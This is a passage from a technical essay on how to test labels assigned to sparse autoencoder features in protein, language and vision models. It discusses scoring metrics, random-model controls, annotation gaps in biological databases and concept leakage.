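Some scores do not distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The neuron is active on test pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

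| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Testing a label requires both precision and recall, because precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "cat" or "dog". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the neuron's activity as the thing to predict.) A common check is to show people the inputs on which a feature is most active and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so it favours broad labels.

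Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing half of a concept's labels and, separately, by adding extra labels. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five did: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, PR-AUC, and intersection over union (the overlap between feature and concept divided by the total area they cover). Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The F1 result applies to the standard version, not to Simon and Zou's, which counts recall by domain.

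### Chance matches

Simon and Zou made about 22 million comparisons per layer. If an unrelated feature and concept had a one-in-100,000 chance of scoring above the cut-off, luck alone would produce about 220 matches. If the researchers then rescored those matches on proteins not used to choose them, each would again have a one-in-100,000 chance of passing, so probably none would.

This works only if the two sets do not share closely related proteins. Researchers can reduce this overlap by grouping proteins by sequence similarity and putting each group entirely in one set.

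Researchers who have too little data to set some aside can correct p-values instead. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false label to 5%. With 22 million tests, a match would need a p-value below about 0.000000002. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and suits a survey of thousands of features, where a few errors do little harm. A researcher relying on one particular label needs stronger evidence for it.

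Rare concepts are a bigger problem than the number of comparisons. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on how far a measured score can be from the true one. For recall, if a researcher makes $m$ comparisons and each concept has at least $n$ examples, then with 95% probability every measured value is within

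$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. For a margin of 0.1, a single comparison needs about 184 examples of the concept, and 22 million comparisons need about 1,030. The number of comparisons therefore matters surprisingly little, because it appears inside a logarithm. But some of Simon and Zou's concepts had barely more than ten domains in the validation set. With ten examples, the margin is 0.43 for a single comparison and above 1 for 22 million, so the formula guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and the real errors are usually smaller. On the other hand, the formula assumes independent examples, and ten domains from closely related proteins are worth fewer than ten.

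### Labels that describe the input

A match can hold on new data without being evidence of what the model has learned. Simon and Zou tested for this by shuffling the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and training SAEs on the scrambled model. These SAEs had no features for Swiss-Prot concepts, but had hundreds that were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. This is probably because the model starts by giving each type of amino acid its own list of numbers, and random layers change these lists without making them indistinguishable.

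A near-perfect score can therefore be the least informative about what a model learned in training. Two of the glycine features that Simon and Zou found in the trained model have F1 scores of 0.995 and 0.990, but even an untrained model can have a feature for glycine. A feature for kinase domains requires training, because an amino acid's identity alone isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a kinase domain.

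The same control gives a less reassuring result for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model write a label for each feature, rather than taking labels from an expert vocabulary. The language model then used the label to judge whether the words marked in each example were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

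In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed active on only one or a few words. A label such as "the word *deadline*" can be accurate in either kind of model, so a high average score does not show that the network has learned anything complex.

Expert vocabularies can provide a more demanding test, as long as their concepts depend on context. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' chess SAEs scored far better on a trained model than on a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from board games because its rare items, such as unusual words, already correspond to distinct meanings.

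### Labels that describe the dictionary

Researchers can also leave the model intact and make parts of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, each feature's vector had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored almost as well as a normal SAE on three standard tests:

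| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatically written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance. But the baseline that came closest to the normal SAE was not fully random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned in training. When the vectors were fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

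Learned and random dictionaries differ more clearly on some tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a random dictionary with the same size and average sparsity as the SAE did clearly worse at matching corresponding symbols. The untrained dictionary in Lu and colleagues' protein study received very few labels. Because the result depends on the task and the vocabulary, each new study needs to run its own comparison with a random or untrained dictionary.

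Even a well-trained SAE may miss most of the features it should find. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A different random start can also produce a different dictionary. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same language model from different starts and found that fewer than 4% of features had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. The requirement was strict, since two features had to be each other's nearest match and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Still, a claim about the model should not depend on one feature in one dictionary. Researchers can check a feature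 by training a second SAE and looking for a feature that has the same label and is active on the same inputs.

### The choice of examples

The examples used for labelling can change a feature's label even when the model stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two collections of annotated photographs. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The researchers also used the concepts from each collection to explain the classifier's predictions. The explanations linked hockey arenas to grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, and to toys and roads with the other.

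They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections contain different mixes of pictures; dogs, for instance, appeared in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. By this standard, Swiss-Prot is an imperfect choice for ESM-2, because curators do not select proteins at random.

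A later method measures how firmly the examples support a label. Yan and colleagues draw 100 random samples from the labelling data, with replacement, and label the feature again each time. They report the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. If "kinase domain" is chosen 98 times, the feature gets only that label, but if it is chosen 60 times and "ATP-binding site" 37 times, the feature gets both. This would not have exposed the pool-table problem, because every sample comes from the same collection and has the same gaps. The method's guarantee also assumes that the correct concept is in the vocabulary.

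Another danger is that the examples of a concept share something besides the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object in an image classifier's activations. For each object, they collected pictures in which the probe wrongly detected it, then trained a new probe to recognise these false positives instead of the object. Although the new probes were trained without any examples of their objects, they detected the objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

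The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together. A "horse" probe may therefore rely heavily on fields and fences. Testing it on more ordinary pictures would not reveal this, because most horses in those pictures also stand in fields. The useful test cases are fields without horses and horses in unusual places. For a feature labelled "active site", the equivalent test would use relatives of the enzyme that have lost the active site but kept the rest of the domain.

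### Groups of features and altered images

The tests so far assume that one feature corresponds to one concept, but several features may share a concept, as in the example of ten chess features for a knight on f3. Three of those features together would have an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.18 for each alone.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match concepts to groups of this kind. Their program first picks the feature that best matches the concept, with extra weight on precision. It then sets aside the images on which this feature is active, picks the feature that best matches the concept in the remaining images, and repeats this step. It stops when another feature would not improve the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, normally three. The group counts as active if any of its features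 is active.

Groups of features score much higher when the features are chosen to complement each other. For one type of SAE, the researchers allowed groups of up to ten features and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. Groups chosen this way scored 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten features with the best individual scores gave only 0.08 and 0.16, because each added feature also brought its own errors.

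To find out whether a group responds to the concept itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to alter one thing in a photograph. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, they changed a single attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. After a change from plain to spotted, the group for "spotted breast" should switch on and the group for "plain breast" should switch off. Their score is

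$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in a group's activity, counted as 1 when it switches on and −1 when it switches off. $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for the removed one. For untrained SAEs and random activations, the score was close to zero.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the alterations. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird pictures, match scores rose up to a dictionary size of 2,048, while the response to alterations peaked early and then fell sharply. Match scores for an untrained SAE also rose with size, since a larger dictionary has more features that could match by chance. Matryoshka SAEs, however, responded better to removed objects up to 2,048 features, and the decline was milder when the activations came from another vision model, DINOv2.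 Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size will depend on the model and the data.

Across all the SAEs for everyday scenes, the match scores for groups of features had almost no correlation with the response to removed objects, and for single features the correlation was negative. A feature labelled "sports ball" is an example of how this can happen. The four pictures on which it was most active all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. Such a feature can match its label well in ordinary photographs and still be active when the ball is removed.

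The right features should also stay unchanged when something else in the picture changes. Groups for objects that the researchers had not edited changed state in about 12% of cases, and groups for unedited bird attributes did so in about 21%. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but the second is about one in five. Imperfect edits may explain some of the changes, because the researchers rejected 10.7% of the bird pictures they rechecked from those that had passed the automatic filter.

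Chess positions and protein sequences are easier to edit than photographs, because a program can move one piece or replace one amino acid exactly. But a single edit may change several concepts at once. For example, moving a knight can alter mobility, threats and king safety, so the researcher has to recompute all the concepts afterwards.

### Presence without use

Altering the input shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which removing a property from a network's activations often left the predictions unchanged, even though a probe had detected the property. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for their AlphaZero probes.

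To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature while the model is running. Ablation sets it to zero. If the output changes, the model depends on the feature in some way, although the label may still be wrong, as with the ablated Geneformer features. If the output stays the same, other features may carry the same information. Steering sets the feature to a chosen value, often a high one where it would normally be inactive, and the effect should be predictable from the label.

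Simon and Zou tried this with three features that are active on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine occurs at regular intervals. They gave ESM-2 a sequence of seven amino acids: methionine, glycine, two prolines, a hidden amino acid and two more prolines. The hidden one is three places after the glycine, so in the collagen pattern it would be another glycine.

The researchers split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error. They raised one of the features at the visible glycine only, added the error back so that nothing else changed, and let the model finish its calculation. The predicted probability of glycine rose at that position and the hidden one. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several more repeats and gradually weakened. For comparison, they steered three features that detect glycine in general, and this affected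 only the steered position.

The comparison makes this a good test because both sets of features are active on glycine, but only the label "glycine in a repeating pattern" predicts an effect three places away. However, the experiment covers only a few features in a model with 8 million parameters. The researchers chose a pattern simple enough to check by looking at the probability of one amino acid, and they say that steering more complex biological concepts remains difficult. The experiment does not show that the model uses its features for kinases or binding sites in the way their labels suggest.

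Steering also needs a comparison with random features, because steering any feature may change the output. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) includes this comparison. The researchers trained a generator to produce protein sequences that activate 30 features typical of proteins in a certain part of the cell. A separate program, ProtGPS, then scored how likely the new proteins were to end up there.

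| Target | Before training | 30 random features | 30 typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Nuclear pore complex | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

For five of the six targets, the typical features worked much better than random ones. For P-bodies they made things worse, so features associated with P-body proteins did not help produce them. The comparison is slightly uneven because the generator activated the random features less completely than the typical ones. The location scores are also predicted rather than measured in cells.

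### Evidence for a claim about behaviour

How much evidence a label needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For a feature labelled "zinc-binding", the claims might be:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The feature tends to be active on zinc-binding amino acids | A high F1 on unrelated proteins, well above the best match in a random dictionary |
| The model learned to distinguish these amino acids | No comparable match in a copy of the model with shuffled weights |
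| The feature responds to the binding site and not to something that accompanies it | Mutations that destroy the site switch the feature off, and similar mutations elsewhere do not |
| The model uses the feature to predict the amino acids at binding sites | Ablation or steering changes these predictions in the expected direction, and more than it does for equally active control features |

Only the last claim is about the model's behaviour, and the ablation result is not enough to support it. Zinc often binds to cysteine, so ablating a cysteine feature could also disrupt predictions at zinc-binding sites. The mutation test is needed to rule this out. The experiment should cover a range of natural proteins, and the researcher should state the expected change before running it. Otherwise, searching many outputs for one that changed would again risk a chance match.

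## How a vocabulary biases what is found

A researcher can test whether a label is right, but these tests don't cover features that have no label or that nobody examined. The vocabulary affects which features get labelled and examined. It can influence a study when researchers score matches, pick features to investigate, choose an SAE, or train one.

### Gaps scored as errors

Suppose a feature is active on every zinc-binding amino acid and nowhere else, but the database records only a share $r$ of these sites. The feature finds every recorded site, so its recall is 1. Only a share $r$ of its activity falls on recorded sites, so its measured precision is $r$, and

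$$F1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

| Share of true sites in the database | F1 of a perfect feature |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.18 |

If the database records less than a third of the sites, even a perfect feature scores below an F1 cut-off of 0.5. Its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of sites recorded. Imperfect features fall below the cut-off at higher values of $r$. When a feature's true precision and recall are equal and the gaps in the database are random, the gaps multiply its F1 by the same factor, $2r/(1+r)$. A feature with a true precision and recall of 0.8 therefore reaches the cut-off only if the database records at least about 45% of the sites.

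Helices are an example of how low $r$ can be. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a structure predictor, uses labels from Swiss-Prot and DSSP, a program that identifies helices from a protein's structure. Swiss-Prot marks 6.2% of the amino acids in its 99 proteins as helix, while DSSP marks 37% in a different set of 393 proteins. If helices are equally common in both sets, Swiss-Prot records about 17% of them, and a perfect helix feature would have an F1 of 0.29 against Swiss-Prot's labels. The estimate is rough because the proteins differ, but only 23 of the 99 Swiss-Prot proteins have any helix marked, which also suggests that many helices are missing.

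An incomplete feature can score higher than a perfect one. Suppose the database records only half of all zinc sites, and those are all in well-studied protein families. A feature that responds only to sites in those families gets an F1 of 1, while a feature that finds every site gets 0.67. Features then score higher for matching the curators' choice of what to study.

Filling gaps in the annotations can lower a score as well as raise it, as Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014) showed for predictors' F-measures in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*. For example, a feature that finds six of ten recorded sites with a precision of 0.75 has an F1 of 0.67. If biologists record ten more sites and the feature is active on none of them, its recall falls to 0.3 and its F1 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues call their label scores lower bounds, but the scores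 are lower bounds only if their features find unrecorded sites about as well as recorded ones.

Researchers who predict protein functions have the same problem. *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that counting unrecorded functions as false positives biases the results. *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* treats proteins without an annotation as unlabelled rather than negative. A researcher would need an estimate of $r$ for each concept to correct a feature's match score in this way.

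### Well-studied genes have more labels

$r$ varies between organisms, so gaps lower some scores more than others, which harms comparisons more than a uniform reduction would. *A thorough analysis of the contribution of experimental, derived and sequence-based predicted protein-protein interactions* notes that a correct prediction is much more likely to count as a false positive in tomato than in yeast, because biologists have studied yeast far more. The gaps are even worse for microbes. *Objective*, a 2014 article on biochemical function, reports experimentally determined functions for only 0.4% of 3.3 million microbial genes. Computational methods had supplied annotations for 76%, and the rest had no known or predicted function.

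Annotation is also uneven within one organism. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured this for human genes with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{i}x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of annotations for gene $i$, and $n$ is the number of genes. The coefficient is 0 when all genes have equally many annotations and approaches 1 when a single gene has them all. Four genes with 1, 1, 1 and 9 annotations have a coefficient of 0.5. The Gene Ontology's coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, although the number of annotations grew almost sixfold. Coefficients for other resources ranged from 0.33 for Reactome's pathways to 0.82 for a database of publications that link genes to diseases.

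Haynes and colleagues simulated different patterns of growth, and the real increase looked most like one in which genes with many annotations attract a growing share of new ones. They blame a cycle that begins with enrichment tests. An experiment produces a long list of genes, and the test picks out those with known functions, leaving out genes with no annotations. Researchers then follow up on the selected genes and add to their annotations.

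Data on 104 human conditions give this explanation some support. The number of publications linking a gene to a disease did not correlate with the evidence from gene expression (−0.003). It correlated only weakly with the gene's number of annotations (0.11), so existing annotations explain little of what researchers choose to study.

The imbalance has lasted. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) counted only annotations with experimental evidence and found inequality coefficients between 0.4 and 0.65 throughout 2013–2022, depending on the measure and the branch of the ontology. However, inequality in what was known about molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51 among proteins that already had annotations by 2013.

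Many annotations also say very little. For 36% of the proteins in Phan and colleagues' data, the only molecular function on record is "protein binding". To measure how informative an annotation is, they calculated

$$\text{information} = \log_2\frac{1}{\Pr(T)}$$

where $\Pr(T)$ is the probability that a protein has the term and all its parents. "Protein binding" carries 0.15 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9. If a feature responds to an unrecorded function that these proteins share, the molecular-function branch offers almost nothing to name it with. Large experiments are one reason for such labels. *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function* found that they cover many proteins but use few terms, most of them general.

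*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied human genes also tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels and in fewer tissues. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* (Maertens, Tran and colleagues, 2020) reports that poorly studied genes in cancer data were more likely to be specific to primates. A feature for a recently evolved process in a single tissue is therefore less likely to get a label than one for cell division, even if the network represents both equally well.

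Missing annotations can cause an enrichment test to miss a pathway. Suppose a cell expresses 2,000 genes, 100 of them in a pathway, and a feature's 20 top genes include ten from that pathway. With complete records, the chance of finding at least that many in a random list of 20 is below one in 100 million. If the database records only half of the pathway's genes, including five of the feature's ten, the p-value rises to about 0.00009. If the test covers 1,000 terms and no other term has a low p-value, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction requires a p-value of 0.00005 or less, so the feature stays unlabelled although half of its top genes belong to the pathway.

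All these studies measured databases, not features, so they do not show how strongly the uneven study of genes affects feature labels. Researchers could find out by comparing the number of annotations for the top genes of labelled and unlabelled features.

### Choosing an SAE by its matches

The vocabulary can affect the results before any feature is labelled. Simon and Zou chose among their 20 SAEs for each layer of ESM-2 using a fifth of their validation proteins and the 135 Swiss-Prot concepts that were common enough in this subset. For each SAE, they averaged the F1 of the best-matching feature for each concept, then kept the SAE with the highest average.

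At most 135 of an SAE's 10,240 features (1.3%) counted towards the choice of SAE. The rest did not affect the score, whether they were meaningful or noise. If one of the 19 rejected SAEs had clearer features for patterns that Swiss-Prot does not record, those features did not raise its score. Checking the matches on held-out proteins does not remove this bias, because those proteins have the same kinds of annotation.

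Selection cannot account for all the matches, however. Simon and Zou selected SAEs in the same way for their shuffled-weight control and found no matches, although they tried only six settings per layer there instead of 20. They report match counts only for the chosen SAEs, so the number of matches that selection added is unknown.

One way to measure this bias would be to choose the SAE using half of the concepts and count matches only for the other half. Closely related concepts, such as two types of kinase domain, would have to stay in the same half.

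The effect may also build up across a field. Parsan and colleagues used the same score to compare two types of SAE. If researchers keep preferring the type that best matches Swiss-Prot, their tools will become better at finding what Swiss-Prot records, but not necessarily anything else.

### Tracing only labelled features

To learn how a network computes something, researchers often trace the effects of a few features through its layers. Labelled features are a natural starting point because they make the results easier to interpret. Kendiukhov began this way in an early study of Geneformer, tracing 30 well-labelled features per layer. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (March 2026), he instead traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 that were active often enough to measure.

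He ablated each feature in 20 K562 cells and recorded how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. A change counted as a connection if it was larger than half a standard deviation and consistent enough. This produced 1,393,850 connections, an average of 343 per feature, but 72 features had more than 1,000 each. The most connected feature, labelled "negative regulation of gene expression", had 2,138.

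Eight of the 20 most connected features had no label from Gene Ontology, KEGG or Reactome. A study of labelled features alone would have missed all eight, including the third most connected feature in the layer.

Eight of the 20 hubs, the most connected features, had no label, which is not unusual. Across all 4,065 features, 46% had none, so a random group of 20 would contain about nine. The 12 labelled hubs have 61% of the top 20's connections, so Kendiukhov's conclusion that unlabelled hubs dominate the map is too strong. The data better support the finding that having a label did not predict how connected a feature was, and Kendiukhov's comparison with the top 100 features agrees. Twenty hubs are too few to rule out a moderate link between labelling and connectedness in either direction.

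The early study's labelled features had many more connections on average, 1,737 against 343, but that study measured 12 later layers instead of three. Per layer, the averages are about 145 and 114. The early study also used 200 cells per feature instead of 20, which makes small effects easier to detect. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that labelled features matter more.

The number of connections also measures only one kind of importance: how many later features change when a feature is ablated, whether or not the model's predictions change. Features that are active on many genes may have more connections simply because ablating them changes the model's activations on more genes.

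In another experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov selected 14 features because their activity rises as immune cells mature, regardless of whether they had labels. Seven had none, so a search restricted to labelled features would have left out half of the candidates. He amplified each feature fivefold in immature cells. All three features from the last layer, two of them unlabelled, shifted the model's output towards that of mature cells in every cell tested. The shifts were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.002 on a scale based on cosine similarity, so their biological significance is doubtful.

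### One label for several features

A coarse label causes a different kind of omission, because it makes the feature seem already explained. Four features that all match "histidine kinase" add one concept to the coverage count, and an auditor who reads only the labels may treat three of them as duplicates. Setlur and colleagues could separate features by geometry in most groups that shared an InterPro label, so features with the same label may often differ.

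Free-text descriptions avoid the limits of a fixed list. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an SAE whose 16,384 features GPT-5 agents have described in detail. However, as Setlur and colleagues point out, such descriptions depend on the existing literature about the proteins involved, so they are likely to share its gaps. Describing every feature also leaves no unlabelled features to investigate, and a feature that is mostly noise may have a convincing name.

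### Training an SAE on the vocabulary

The vocabulary has the most influence when researchers use it to train the SAE. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this in *ProtSAE* for the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Their SAE has defined units, each assigned to a concept such as a Gene Ontology term, and free units with no assigned meaning.

For each defined unit $i$, a linear predictor estimates the probability that the concept is present:

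$$\pi_i = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{T}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + b_i\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\mathbf{x}$ holds the activations. The predictor learns from protein annotations in Swiss-Prot. The defined unit then uses the same direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, multiplied by a learned scale. Training for accurate reconstruction can change the scale but not the direction, so the annotations determine what the unit responds to.

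The relations in the ontology guide the training too. Each term corresponds to a ball in the space of activations, and a more specific term should lie inside its parent. For a term $i$ that is a kind of $j$, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert + b_i - b_j - \gamma\right)$$

where $b_i$ and $b_j$ serve as the radii and $\gamma$ is a small margin. The penalty is zero when the ball for "metalloendopeptidase activity", for instance, fits inside the ball for "endopeptidase activity".

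Liu and colleagues found that the SAE tended to reconstruct the activations from the free units and make little use of the defined ones. They therefore added forced activation, which requires a concept's unit to be at least as active as the average free unit whenever the predictor gives that concept a probability above 0.5.

The method was tested by predicting Gene Ontology terms for proteins. The table gives averages over the three branches of the ontology. $F_{\max}$ is the highest F-score across all thresholds, and AUC measures how well a method ranks proteins with a term above those without it.

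| Method | $F_{\max}$ | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE does much better than the ordinary SAE, as expected, since only ProtSAE used the annotations to learn its features. The linear probe is a fairer comparison because it also learned directly from annotations, and ProtSAE does better than the probe on two measures and worse on one. A defined unit is best understood as a probe built into an SAE. Its success shows that a linear predictor can read the concept from the activations, but not that the SAE would have learned the concept without annotations. Concept coverage also loses its usual meaning, because each chosen concept has a unit from the start.

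One of Liu and colleagues' own experiments suggests that expert concepts are not the most natural way to divide up the activations. When they let the reconstruction objective change the directions of the defined units, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUC fell sharply, so the directions that best reconstruct the activations differed from those that best predict the annotations.

Gaps in the database also bias the predictor, because it treats a missing annotation as a negative example. If a random share $r$ of true cases is annotated, the best estimate it can learn for a true case is $r$. When $r$ is below 0.5, forced activation may never switch on, even for a concept that the model represents perfectly. If the gaps are not random, the predictor can lower its error by learning which kinds of protein biologists have studied. Liu and colleagues limited the problem by using only proteins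 with experimental or similarly strong evidence, but even these proteins lack annotations for many terms that apply to them.

### Concept leakage and free units

Concept leakage occurs when information ends up in units whose labels do not mention it. Information about a named concept can leak into the free units, as it did in ProtSAE before forced activation. Other information can also leak into a named unit, so that a unit labelled "kinase" partly encodes the protein's species or length. In both cases, the labels are a misleading guide to where the network encodes information.

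Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tried to prevent the first kind of leakage in GPT-2, a small language model. They first trained an SAE in the normal way and then assigned a slot to each of six relations, such as birth city, in questions about 1,000 invented people. A further 10,000 features stayed free. The second stage of training penalised correlation between the slots and the free features:

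$$\mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \left\lVert\text{corr}(\mathbf{z}_{\text{concept}}, \mathbf{z}_{\text{rest}})\right\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared correlations between every slot and every free feature. Switching the active slot from one relation to another made GPT-2 give the matching answer in up to 94.8% of cases, so the slots do give control over the model. But Yang and colleagues state that the one-to-one mapping is a product of their training and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

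Their training also encourages the second kind of leakage, because a separate part of the objective rewards the slots for predicting the answer itself. This can push the "birth city" slot to encode the specific city in the strength of its activation, which a reader cannot tell from the label.

The correlation penalty could also hide discoveries. Suppose a protein SAE has a slot for kinases, and the network also represents an unknown subfamily that makes up a tenth of kinases. A free feature for the subfamily is active only on kinases, so its correlation with a perfect kinase slot is about 0.3, and the penalty discourages the SAE from learning it. Free features can more easily represent concepts unrelated to the vocabulary, but many new findings in biology are refinements of something already known.

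Some autoencoders for single-cell data use a similar division. Each named unit can affect only the genes in one known gene program, while a few free units can affect any gene and so can represent programs missing from the database. Here too, if a known program overlaps with an unknown one, the named unit may represent the shared part, leaving only the rest to the free unit.

Researchers can reduce the vocabulary's influence by introducing it after training the SAE. *CASL* (2026), a method for image generators, trains an SAE without concepts and then learns a linear mapping between selected features and human concepts, so the concepts don't affect how the SAE divides up the activations. By contrast, *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) builds the SAE around a predefined concept structure. That may be reasonable for controlling a model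 in known ways, but it is a poor starting point for finding out what else the model has learned.

### Why researchers still need known concepts

Researchers still need expert vocabularies because known concepts are the main check that a method finds anything real. Korznikov and colleagues could tell that three of their SAEs had missed more than nine in ten of the true features only because they had put those features into the artificial data themselves. Nobody knows the full list of true features in a protein model, and Swiss-Prot concepts are the closest substitute.

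If an SAE has no feature for kinases, a large and well-studied protein family, there is little reason to trust its unlabelled features as discoveries. Ablation can show that an unlabelled feature affects the output, and training a second SAE can show that it is reproducible, but neither shows what the feature represents, if anything.

But a method that recovers half of the known concepts may recover a much smaller share of the unknown ones. Biologists tend to discover common and widely conserved patterns first, and these are probably also the easiest for an SAE to learn. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the best SAE found mostly the most common features.

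For a stricter check, researchers could choose an SAE and label its features with an old release of a database, then score the labels against annotations added since. Jiang and colleagues compared Swiss-Prot's experimental annotations from January 2011 and January 2014 this way to study function predictors. The researchers would at least not have known the new annotations when they chose the SAE. But the new annotations would still be biased towards well-studied biology if they continue to go mainly to genes that already have many, a pattern Haynes and colleagues found.

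## Finding features that have no expert name

Reference vocabularies don't contain concepts that experts have yet to name, so researchers need another way to find them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between human knowledge, $H$, and machine knowledge, $M$. Probes for known concepts, such as those that McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero, can only find concepts in the overlap, $M \cap H$. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in $M - H$, the machine knowledge that humans lack. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

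### Unknown to the researcher or to the field

An SAE needs no list of concepts, so it is an obvious tool for this search. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They were responding to two large comparisons in which SAEs did badly. In one, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better on 113 text-classification tasks than classifiers trained directly on a language model's activations. In the other, across 500 concepts, simple prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a concept in a text and at making a model write about it.

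In both comparisons, the researchers named the concept in advance, so they could train a classifier on labelled examples. The SAE then had no advantage, because its reconstruction holds no information that the original activations lack. But a classifier can't be used to find concepts that nobody has named. Peng and colleagues contrast these results with a study of news headlines, which used an SAE to produce candidate concepts and then selected those that predicted reader engagement. It found more statistically significant predictors than methods without an SAE. Faulty features do less harm here, because the researchers can label the headlines for the concept afterwards and check the prediction without the SAE.

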